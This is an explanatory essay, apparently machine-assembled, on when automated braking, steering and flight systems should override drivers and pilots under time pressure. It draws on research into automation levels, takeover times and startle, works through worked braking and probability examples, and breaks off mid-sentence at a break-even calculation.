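# When automated systems should override human control under time pressure

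## What it means for a machine to override a person

Many cars and aircraft have automated systems that can brake, steer or limit a manoeuvre without a command from the driver or pilot. Emergency braking is the simplest example. Suppose a driver is following another car along a motorway at 100 km/h and glances down at a phone for two seconds, just as the car ahead brakes hard. The driver's car travels about 56 metres during the glance, and the driver must still look up, understand the brake lights and move a foot to the pedal. Meanwhile, the car's systems have detected that the gap is closing and that nobody is pressing the brake. They can sound an alarm and leave the braking to the driver, or they can apply the brakes themselves.

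An override is an intervention in which a machine acts without, or against, the command of the person in control. An emergency braking system acts without a command when it applies the brakes, while a steering wheel that holds firm as the driver tries to turn it acts against one. Some overrides are false interventions, which occur when there was no danger or when the person's action was right. Because both people and machines make mistakes, designers have to decide whether the person or the machine has final authority, meaning the power to determine what the vehicle does when the two conflict.

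The word "autonomy" causes confusion in this debate because engineers apply it to machines and philosophers apply it to people. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recalls public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes favoured autonomous software that takes the initiative on a user's behalf, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. He was defending something close to personal autonomy, which means that people govern their own actions. A machine that performs a function people used to perform is better called automated. More automation does not always mean less personal autonomy. A driver who switches on cruise control gives up control of the speed, but chooses to do so and can take it back. An override is different because the driver makes no such choice at the time.

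### Sharing and trading control

The standard vocabulary comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time. They trade control when they work on it at different times, with one replacing the other.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes forms of shared control called extension, relief and partitioning. Power steering extends what the driver's arms can do. A lane-keeping system relieves the driver by adding a little torque to the wheel to keep the car near the centre of its lane. Partitioning divides the job, so the driver might steer while the computer manages the speed. Airline pilots instead trade control with the automation throughout a flight. They usually navigate by hand during take-off, often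 give the whole task to the automation in cruise, and may take part of it back for the descent.

The boundary between shared and traded control depends partly on what counts as a task. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, treat speed and steering as separate tasks, so for them a driver who uses adaptive cruise control has traded away control of speed. Inagaki treats driving as one function and counts the same arrangement as sharing. Both descriptions are consistent. De Winter and colleagues also exclude warnings from shared control because a warning leaves the person to decide and act alone.

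Whether a machine overrides a person depends largely on who starts the trade of control between them. A driver starts one by pressing the cruise-control button, but in emergency braking the computer starts it, at a moment the driver did not choose. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, conclude that when the machine starts the trade, the person is not in command, at least for a while, because the machine has determined both that a change of control is necessary and when it happens.

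### The ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-level scale describing how a person and a computer divide the work of choosing and carrying out an action. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft, trains, cars and nuclear plants, mostly in a shortened version that Sheridan published in 1992.

| Level | What the computer does | Who has final authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Person |
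| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Person |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Person |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Computer, unless the person vetoes in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Computer |
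| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Computer |
| 10 | Selects and carries out everything, ignoring the person | Computer |

Inagaki puts the loss of final authority at level 6, although the person still has a veto there, because of what happens when the person does nothing. If the pilot is busy, confused or unconscious, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The person's authority at level 6 depends on noticing the proposal, judging it and objecting before the time runs out. How much authority a person has therefore depends on the length of the veto as well as the level. Most people would still be in charge in any ordinary sense if they had ten minutes to object, but almost nobody would be with half a second, and the veto is short in an emergency.

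Two aircraft systems show the difference. The collision-avoidance system in airliners, as Inagaki described it in 2003, is at level 4. It calls out an instruction such as "climb", and pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but the system is not connected to the controls and pilots may disregard an instruction they are sure is wrong. A ground-collision system for combat aircraft is at level 6. It gives a "pull up" warning, does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, and flies the recovery itself if the pilot does not respond.

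The scale also has a gap where emergencies fall. At level 6 the computer takes time to allow a veto, while at level 7 it informs the person only after acting. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), describes an extra level, 6.5, which he and his colleagues added in 1998. At this level the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it. The person cannot veto the action but has some chance of not being surprised by it.

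The scale describes design options but not how to choose among them. Sheridan himself later doubted that anyone could turn the division of work between people and machines into a science. In a comment reprinted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

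### Missing actions and wrong actions

The scale describes how the computer comes to act. It fits emergency braking well, but less well when the danger comes from something the person is doing. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish these situations. In a missing-action case, the person fails to do something the situation requires, as when the distracted driver does not brake. In a wrong-action case, the person does, or is about to do, something dangerous. Their example is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind in the next lane.

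A computer has to check for missing actions and wrong actions in opposite orders. To catch a missing action, it monitors the traffic first. If it detects a hazard, it checks whether the driver is responding, which is easy because modern cars already record electronically whether the driver is pressing the brake. To catch a wrong action, it monitors the driver first. If it detects an upcoming lane change, it checks whether the next lane is clear. This is harder because intervening once the car is crossing the line may be too late, so the computer has to infer what the driver intends. More frequent glances at the side mirror can suggest a lane change, but people also glance at mirrors for other reasons.

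Drivers also react differently to the two kinds of override. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which people readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes, even though blocking prevented more collisions than a warning did. The simulated computer never misread the traffic or the driver, so these drivers were not reacting to false interventions. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want to do. A simulator carries no real danger, but the conjecture fits the difference between the cases, because the driver changing lanes, unlike the distracted driver, had a plan for the machine to defeat.

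### From warning to takeover

The mildest response to either case is a warning by sound, light or vibration. A warning is not an override, because the machine does nothing to the vehicle and the person keeps every control.

Soft protection resists the person's input but yields if they push harder. For example, the steering wheel may become stiffer than usual during a lane change, but the driver can still turn it with extra force. With hard protection, the person cannot overcome the intervention while it lasts. The car ignores the driver's steering for a short time. In a full takeover, the machine also performs a manoeuvre of its own, such as braking the car or pulling an aircraft up and away from the ground.

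The available grades depend on whether the person is taking a wrong action or failing to act. All the grades are possible for a wrong action, and the middle ones matter most. Soft and hard protection both work on the person's input, and a driver who is looking at a phone instead of braking gives them no input to resist. The practical choice for a missing action is therefore between a warning and a takeover, though the designer can soften a takeover by letting the driver take back control once it has begun.

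Soft protection is the hardest grade to classify. The driver and the machine both apply force to the wheel at once, which looks like sharing control, but they have opposing aims. Inagaki and Sheridan describe it as a pair of trades, in which the machine takes authority and the driver can take it back by pushing harder. Soft protection is attractive because the driver makes the final decision. Its weakness is that a determined driver will push through the resistance even when wrong, while a hesitant driver may give in to it even when right. Which grade prevents the most harm depends on how often each of these happens and how often the machine is mistaken.

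### The principle of human-centred automation

Aviation researchers had a general answer to the question of authority before most cars had any of these systems. The first principle in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), is that "the human operator must be in command". The other principles support it. To command, the pilot must be involved in the flight, and to be involved, the pilot must have information. Automated systems must also be predictable enough for the pilot to notice when they go wrong. Inagaki traces the principle to Billings and to David Woods, a researcher on people's work with automated systems. In Inagaki's stricter version, the person keeps final authority and only the person may choose when control changes hands, so any override that the machine starts violates it.

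Billings argues partly from responsibility. The pilot answers for the safety of the flight, so US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to protect it. If designers take away that authority but leave the responsibility, pilots have to answer for things they cannot control. In slides from 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly said that if the pilot is responsible for safety, the design must let the pilot intervene, and it asked who is responsible if the pilot is not. Road law has followed a similar principle. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances".

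Another argument is that machines fail, digital ones in ways nobody predicted, and someone has to notice the failure and carry on safely. Billings gives the example of electronic engine controllers that cut an engine to idle when they detected it turning too fast, whether or not the aircraft's other engines were running. This rule was sensible for a single engine but could leave an aircraft without thrust. Pilots could not disable the function, which Billings called potentially "insubordinate".

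Billings also credits people with abilities that the computers of the time lacked: picking out a signal in noise, reasoning under uncertainty, and using analogy when experience does not cover a problem. Aircraft sometimes break in ways their designers did not foresee, as a United Airlines DC-10 did at Sioux City in 1989 after a catastrophic engine failure. Limits that suit every foreseen flight may be wrong in such an emergency. In one incident report, the pilots of a wide-body airliner avoided a collision only by banking abruptly to 50 degrees. In several other cases, pilots pulled harder than the legal load limits allowed, and nearly all recovered their aircraft, though with damage. Hard limits would have prevented those manoeuvres, so Billings preferred soft ones. Airbus and Boeing have since disagreed on much the same question.

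These cases show that hard limits can lead to deaths. They do not show how often, because Billings gives no matching count of pilots whom a hard limit would have saved. The principle also does not depend on pilots being reliable. Billings begins the report by naming human error as the dominant cause of aircraft accidents, and one of the principles is that automated systems must monitor the human operator. The disagreement is over what a machine should do once it has detected a human error. Billings usually answers that it should warn the pilot early enough for the pilot to recognise and correct the problem.

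That answer assumes there is time, and Billings allowed that designers must use automation where a task is too time-critical for people to perform effectively. The engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, argued in 1988 that people are least able to direct an aid when they most need it, because anyone with enough attention to spare to instruct the machine could probably do the job without it. The designers of Aegis, a naval air-defence system, provided for both situations. In one mode, the computer prepares the weapon and an operator must press the fire button. In another, the computer fires without the operator, for attacks that leave too little time for a person to complete the necessary steps.

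Even a prompt and correct decision may not be enough to prevent an accident. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb immediately after a ground-proximity warning, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft hit the terrain. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. This would have been an override, because the mechanism would have acted without a command, but it would have helped the pilots do what they were trying to do.

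Every emergency has a time budget, which runs from the first usable sign of danger to the last moment at which harm can be avoided. Final authority is useful to a driver or pilot only if they can notice the danger, understand it and act within that time. What should the machine do when they can't?

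## What people can decide in a few seconds

A driver or pilot who meets a sudden danger has to notice it, understand it, choose what to do and act. Engineers divide the work of an automated system into similar steps, which Inagaki lists as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A person's response succeeds only if all four steps fit within the time available, and in a take-off emergency pilots have one or two seconds for all of them.

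Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people keep track of complex situations, defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Inagaki and Sheridan link a failure at each level to a different mistake. A distracted driver who fails at level 1 does not see the brake lights ahead, and so does not know that any action is needed. A driver who fails at level 2 sees the lights but assumes the other car is slowing for a bend, and only eases off the accelerator. A driver who fails at level 3 realises that the other car is stopping but misjudges how soon the gap will close, and brakes too late.

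Failures at the first level, taking in information, are common. In a review of US airliner accident reports, Endsley traced 31% of the accidents involving pilot error to problems of attention at this level. A warning helps people most here because it draws their attention, but they still have to work out what it is about, decide what to do and move.

Someone can also succeed at all three levels and still crash. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that correct awareness does not prevent an accident if too little time remains to act on it.

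### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, when an obstacle appears 80 metres ahead. Full braking slows the car at 7 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 27.8² / 14, or about 55 metres. That leaves 25 metres, or 0.9 seconds, in which to start braking, although the car would take 2.9 seconds to reach the obstacle without braking.

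A car is travelling at about 100 km/h when an obstacle appears 80 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 42 metres before the brakes take effect. The car cannot stop in the remaining 38 metres and hits the obstacle at about 55 km/h. An automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds covers only 8 metres before braking and stops the car in about 63 metres, 17 metres short of the obstacle.

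A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is moderate. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) cites research in which people driving manually took about one second to respond to sudden braking ahead. In another experiment, the automation failed just as the car in front braked. Drivers using adaptive cruise control took an average of 2.1 seconds to brake, and those who also had steering assistance took 2.5. The manual and assisted figures come from different experiments, so the size of the difference between them is uncertain, but the table shows how much a delay of about that size would matter with an obstacle 80 metres ahead.

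| Reaction time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m | Stops after 63 m |
| 1.0 s | 28 m | Hits the obstacle at 23 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 42 m | Hits at 55 km/h |
| 2.1 s | 58 m | Hits at 78 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 69 m | Hits at 90 km/h |

How much the faster system helps depends on the distance to the obstacle. If the obstacle is more than 97 metres away, both the system and the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stop in time. Between 63 and 97 metres, only the system does. At less than 63 metres, neither can avoid a collision, but the system hits the obstacle more slowly. At 50 metres, for example, the impact speed is 49 km/h for the system and 92 km/h for the driver.

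All this assumes that after 0.3 seconds the system has correctly identified an obstacle. It could wait another 0.6 seconds to make sure and still stop in time, whereas the driver has no such margin.

### Speed against accuracy

Deciding sooner usually means deciding on less evidence. Psychologists describe this trade-off with evidence-accumulation models. For example, a driver may have to judge whether the car ahead is braking hard or only slowing a little. Each moment of looking adds evidence to a running total, moving it up towards "brake" or down towards "carry on". The evidence is noisy, so the total wanders, and the driver decides when it reaches a threshold on either side. With lower thresholds, the driver decides sooner, but noise is more likely to carry the total to the wrong threshold.

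In a simple version, the total starts at zero and moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, with random noise of size σ. The thresholds lie at a distance a above and below the start. The results are then:

- probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^(2av/σ²))
- average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/σ²)

With v and σ both set to 1 and time in seconds, moving the threshold has these effects:

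| Threshold (a) | Average decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 s | 27% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 s | 12% |
| 1.5 | 1.36 s | 5% |

These numbers illustrate the model and are not measurements of drivers. They cover only the decision, not the additional time it takes to notice the car and move a foot. Halving the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 shortens the decision by about half a second and more than doubles the errors.

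Clearer evidence makes decisions faster and more accurate. If v doubles while the threshold stays at 1.0, the average decision time falls to 0.48 seconds and errors fall to 2%. A radar that measures closing speed directly can therefore be faster and more accurate than a driver judging it by eye. The machine's designers still have to set a threshold for how much evidence it needs before it acts.

Braking for nothing is also usually less harmful than failing to brake for a real obstacle, so a driver with little time to decide may sensibly accept less evidence for braking, but not for continuing to drive. That driver will brake unnecessarily more often, but may still be making the best use of the time.

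For *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from different outcomes on the road. In two driving-simulator studies with 54 participants each, an automated car then suggested what to do about a route choice, an overtaking manoeuvre or a possible collision. The researchers compared participants' choices with the best ones available, given the ratings and the accuracy of the car's suggestions. When participants had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best. With less time, they made simpler and more cautious choices, such as avoiding the possible collision whatever the car suggested.

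The 3.5-second limit applies to people responding to suggestions in a simulator, and other decisions will have different limits. The simpler behaviour is not clearly a mistake. If a collision is far worse than an unnecessary manoeuvre, always manoeuvring to avoid one is a good rule for someone who has no time to judge whether the suggestion is right.

### Startle, narrowed attention and overload

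In the simple model, people take in evidence at a steady rate, but a real emergency can slow them down.

One cause is startle, a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, distinguish it from surprise, which comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. A quiet failure, or the absence of something expected, can surprise a pilot without startling them. Startle begins before the person knows what has happened. Facial muscles react after about 14 milliseconds, while the front part of the brain takes around 500 milliseconds to process the event.

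The after-effects last much longer. Diarra and colleagues report that startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and impairs thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. In the braking example, the car would reach the obstacle within the first 3 seconds.

People can still act despite disruption. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots each fly eight flights in a moving simulator. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a false stall warning and heavy cargo breaking loose. While flying, the pilots also heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Pilots who reported stronger startle answered more slowly, but surprise had no significant association with speed.

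Chen and colleagues had told the pilots to put flying first, so slower answers show that they had less attention to spare, not that they flew worse. The pilots also rated their own startle after each flight, and those who had struggled may have remembered being more startled than they were. Some earlier experiments found that startle had little effect, or even improved performance under heavy mental load. The evidence that startle can slow people down is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much it slows them.

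A startled person may also do the wrong thing quickly. Diarra and colleagues cite Colgan Air Flight 3407, whose pilot responded to a stall by pulling back on the controls. Pulling back raises the nose and deepens a stall, while recovery requires lowering the nose.

Strong startle can also narrow attention, so that people concentrate on the alarming event and miss other information, including information that would explain it. Overload has a similar effect even without startle, because people can attend to and hold in mind only so much at once. More warnings, or louder ones, can make a person's response worse, and aircraft designers already allow for this. Inagaki explains that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots are committed to flying.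 The designers judged that the pilots would do better without the alarm for a while.

### Taking back control from an automated car

The largest body of measurements comes from cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and ask the driver to resume control when they reach those limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers by drivers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually identify that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

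Takeover times have no single typical value. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases, led by Bo Zhang, which found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. They also cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may have been faster because they were watching for problems, unlike passengers reading or watching films. Even 2.72 seconds is too slow for the braking example, because the car would already have covered 76 of the 80 metres.

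People take longer to resume control when they don't have to hurry. Eriksson tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to resume control or told them that automation was available again, and they could wait until they felt safe to comply. They took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control when they had nothing else to do, and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Individual takeovers ranged from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds without the magazine and from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds with it. These were planned handovers, and the same drivers could probably have been faster in an emergency.

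The kind of distraction affects how quickly drivers take over. In a 2016 experiment by Moritz Körber and others, which Liang and colleagues tabulate, a phone conversation changed average takeover times by less than 0.4 seconds. A conversation leaves the driver's eyes free to look at the road, while a magazine occupies both eyes and hands. Heavy traffic, which gives the driver more to understand and fewer safe choices, added about a second compared with light traffic.

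Distraction also affects how well people regain control. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. On one drive, people read words on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. On another, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. When the automation failed on the drive with the search task, they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often. Their eyes moved erratically between the road and the dashboard, probably because they were trying to find out what had happened and whether the automation was still on.

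### Why an average is a poor safety limit

If a car designer guarantees drivers only the median takeover time, half of all takeovers will take longer than that. In Eriksson's experiment, a limit of 4.6 seconds would have been too short for half of the takeovers by people who had nothing else to do, and for more than half of those by people who were reading.

Takeover times are also skewed to the right. Most are short, but some are much longer, and a confused driver may need ten or twenty seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 143 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.8 seconds, the slowest takeover time.

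Eriksson argues that designers should look at the range of performance, and notes that they commonly aim to accommodate 90% of users. Even if 95% of takeovers met the time limit, 50,000 in every million would be too late. Most of those might be harmless on an empty road, but the designer needs to know what the car will do in each one.

Average takeover times also leave out drivers who never take over. In a 1997 experiment that Eriksson cites, more than a third of drivers did not regain control after their adaptive cruise control failed. In another experiment, drivers took an average of 4.3 seconds to take over, but the critical event came only 2 seconds after the request.

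### Why a fast takeover may be a bad one

People can put their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic. Liang and colleagues report that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. Understanding the situation takes longer and depends more on what is happening around the car.

Hurrying drivers can therefore shorten their takeover times but worsen their driving. For example, a driver who swerves into the next lane after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror first. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and others, drivers took over in 2.1 seconds on average when the request came 5 seconds before the hazard, and in 2.9 seconds when it came 7 seconds before. Liang and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that short notice tends to produce quick takeovers but also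 poor control and overreactions.

Measures of good driving can also mislead. Some researchers count a takeover as successful if the car stays many seconds away from a collision throughout. A driver can achieve that by braking violently, which may be uncomfortable and surprise the driver behind.

In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, researchers recommended giving drivers an average of 6 seconds' notice on top of a takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, or nearly 9 seconds in all. This is the time until the car reaches the hazard, so it includes the time needed to brake or change lanes, and drivers must start responding sooner. Much longer notice can also cause problems, because drivers who see no reason for a request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

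A car can give the driver several seconds' notice before it reaches roadworks or the end of a mapped motorway, but not when an obstacle appears 80 metres ahead. Waiting for the driver to take over would then use up the time available for braking.

### When people decide fast and well

The experiments so far mostly tested ordinary drivers, or pilots facing events designed to disturb them. Research on experts gives reasons for more confidence in people. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared several options. They usually recognised the kind of fire, and a suitable action came to mind with it. George Kaempf, Steve Wolf and Thomas Miller later examined 183 decisions by military tactical commanders and classed 95% of them as made by recognition.

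Recognition saves time because it almost removes the step of choosing, but the other steps remain. Suppose the driver in the braking example spends 0.4 of the 1.5 seconds noticing the danger, 0.4 understanding it, 0.2 choosing what to do and 0.5 moving a foot to the pedal and pressing it. A driver who recognises the danger and skips the choice reacts in 1.3 seconds and still hits the obstacle, at 45 km/h instead of 55. Recognition might also speed up understanding, but the driver would have to save at least another 0.4 seconds to stop in time. The 95% figure describes how the commanders decided, not how often they were right.

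The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that a rule using only the single best piece of evidence can predict new cases as well as a statistical method that weighs everything, and sometimes better. The statistical method can go wrong by fitting its weights to chance patterns in the data used to set them. When there is little data and much uncertainty, ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate as well as faster. Sailors and pilots use a simple rule to avoid collisions without calculating speeds or distances: if another vessel or aircraft stays at the same angle while getting closer, the two are on course to collide.

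These findings weaken the idea that a quick human decision must be a poor one. But in a 2009 article, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for work on errors of judgement, agreed that people can trust expert intuition only if the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Simple rules also have to suit the situation, so someone has to discover which rule works, and the person using it has to recognise when it applies.

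Some emergencies meet these conditions. Drivers judge the gap to the car ahead thousands of times a year, and they find out at once when they misjudge it. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators until they know the response by heart. Experience can matter a great deal. During the air war over Vietnam, most of the American pilots lost were on one of their first ten missions. The US Air Force responded with exercises such as Red Flag, which gave new crews something close to combat experience before their first real missions.

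Many rare emergencies give people little chance to learn from practice. Few drivers have ever braked as hard as their car allows, and fewer have done it often enough to learn from the results. Near misses give poor feedback because a lucky driver may conclude that the decision was good. Pilots can practice emergencies in a simulator, but they are hard to surprise there because they expect something to fail. Chen and colleagues planned extra surprising events for this reason and call for more realistic ways of surprising pilots in training.

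Experts can also recognise the wrong pattern. An unusual failure may look so much like a familiar one that the expert thinks of the familiar response and confidently makes a mistake at level 2. Rare failures are a problem for machines too, because their designers may not have foreseen them. The case for letting the machine override is therefore strongest when sensors can easily identify the danger but a person has too little time to respond, as with the obstacle 80 metres ahead.

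### Why people cannot always ask for help

One way to keep people in charge is to let them call on the machine when they need it. Rouse objected that anyone with the attention to instruct the machine could probably do the job without it. Calling for help involves all four steps of a response, because a person has to notice that they are falling behind, understand what the machine can do, choose to use it and give the command. These steps take up the same limited attention that the original task needs. Rouse concluded that the machine may sometimes have to start helping on its own.

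Laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews only partly support this. In 1994, William Harris and others found that letting people switch on automation themselves was less useful when their workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. A 1993 experiment found that tired people were less likely to switch it on, even when they were supposed to. But in 1991, Peter Hancock and others found that people managed one of several simultaneous tasks more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to use automation. Another experiment found a slight disadvantage when the computer decided. These results suggest that people direct a machine well when they have attention to spare, but less well when they are tired or face a sudden demand.

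Even being consulted takes some of an operator's attention. Inagaki and colleagues simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant and compared different ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. The procedure was fastest when the computer gave the operator a limited time to veto each action. The operator's mental workload was lowest when the computer acted first and informed the operator afterwards.

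Rouse's argument is weaker when asking the system to act is much easier than doing the task by hand. A disoriented pilot might manage to press one button that starts a long recovery manoeuvre, even if they could not fly it themselves. In emergency braking, asking is no easier, because a driver who could press a button within 0.9 seconds to make the car brake could have pressed the brake pedal instead.

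## Warning, resistance or takeover: a comparison by probability

A warning works only if the driver responds to it. An automatic intervention needs no response, but it may brake the car or stiffen the wheel when nothing is wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the two by calculating how often each prevents an accident and how often each is triggered by mistake.

### When the driver fails to brake

In their model, the traffic situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either taking the necessary action (A) or not (NA). The computer classifies both and can get either wrong. Quotation marks show the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe.

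In a missing-action case, the computer has to recognise both the danger and the driver's failure to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that its errors on these two points are independent, so the probabilities multiply. The chance of preventing the accident is:

- for automatic braking, P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)
- for a warning, P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds|warning)

The extra factor cannot be greater than 1, so with the same sensors a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking.

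Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and that drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, of the accidents, and a warning prevents 66%. In 1,000 emergencies, both systems miss about 60 because the computer fails to recognise the situation. The warning system fails in another 282 because the driver does not respond in time, and better sensors would not prevent those accidents.

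Real-world comparisons are harder to interpret than the model. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers 62 trucking companies. Trucks with collision warnings had 22% fewer crashes per mile than trucks with neither system, while trucks with automatic braking had only 12% fewer. The model compares a warning and an intervention using the same sensors and drivers, but these trucks may have differed in other ways, and the totals include crashes that neither system could prevent. The results therefore don't refute the model, though its ranking doesn't predict what any particular braking system will achieve.

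The computer can also brake when the driver is already braking. This should be rare, and the driver may notice only that the car slows a little harder than expected. Braking in a safe situation is a more serious mistake, because the car may be hit from behind. This happens with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). A false warning is equally likely but does less harm.

### When the driver changes lanes into danger

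In a wrong-action case, the computer has to recognise that the driver is about to change lanes and that the next lane is unsafe. A now stands for the lane change, and hard protection prevents the collision with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U). For soft protection or a warning, the probability is that product times the chance that the driver gives up the manoeuvre.

Suppose the computer recognises 80% of intended lane changes in time and 95% of unsafe lanes. Suppose drivers abandon the lane change 85% of the time when the wheel resists and 70% of the time when they hear a warning. These numbers are also invented.

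| Response | Calculation | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Hard protection | 0.80 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Soft protection | 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 | 65% |
| Warning | 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 | 53% |

Hard protection always does at least as well as soft protection or a warning. Soft protection does better than a warning if it persuades more drivers, but the model does not determine whether it does.

Warnings, soft protection and hard protection are equally likely to oppose a safe lane change, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but the consequences differ. Hard protection prevents the lane change, soft protection makes the driver push harder, and a warning only annoys the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily make these mistakes rare. Engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and drivers disagree about how large a gap is safe. *The influence of distraction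 and driving context on driver response*, by Lees and Lee, accordingly separates false alarms, which correspond to no threat and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, where the algorithm finds a hazard and the driver does not.

To estimate the drawbacks of hard protection, we need two more invented numbers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 intended lane changes is dangerous, and the computer classifies 2% of safe lanes as unsafe. Over 10,000 lane changes, hard protection prevents about 1.1 more collisions than soft protection and blocks about 160 safe lane changes. If pushing through soft protection has no downside for the driver, hard protection is better only when a collision is more than 140 times as bad as a blocked lane change. A collision is easily that much worse than waiting behind a lorry for a few seconds, but it may not be that much worse than a blocked lane change when the driver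 needs the next lane to avoid something in the road.

### How many interventions are false

A 94% success rate applies only to real emergencies, and almost all driving is safe. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the moments the computer checks is dangerous, and that it classifies 1 in 1,000 safe moments as unsafe. The table shows the results for 10 million checked moments in which the driver is not braking.

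| | Dangerous moments | Safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Computer brakes | about 940 | about 9,900 |
| Computer does not brake | about 60 | about 9,989,100 |

Only about 9% of the interventions respond to a real danger. The computer judges 99.9% of safe moments correctly, but safe moments are so common that its mistakes in the other 0.1% outnumber the emergencies. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem for warnings: collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate may be wrong most of the time when it sounds.

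A "checked moment" here means an occasion that calls for a judgement, such as a car ahead slowing down, rather than a single sensor reading. If each reading counted, at ten readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would brake the car needlessly every 100 seconds on average, which drivers wouldn't accept.

Field data confirm that crashes are rare. In a one-year study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), 169 drivers used 150 trucks fitted with warning and automatic braking systems. The researchers sampled 6,000 activations, but in over 3 million miles they found no rear-end crash of the type the systems are designed to prevent. Some activations may have prevented one, so the lack of crashes does not show that there was no danger. In *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, Svenson, Grove and colleagues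 classified activations as false, advisory or imminent. "Advisory" meant a possible threat, which a model with only safe and unsafe situations cannot represent.

### The break-even point

A system that is usually wrong when it brakes may still be worth having, because a crash is much worse than an unnecessary stop. Whether it is worth having depends on how much worse the crash would be.

Let C be the loss from a crash and F the loss from a false intervention. Let r be the share of moments that are dangerous, d the detection rate P("U"|U), and f the false-alarm rate P("U"|S). Assume for now that a crash is certain without intervention and that braking always prevents it. Braking is then better than doing nothing when

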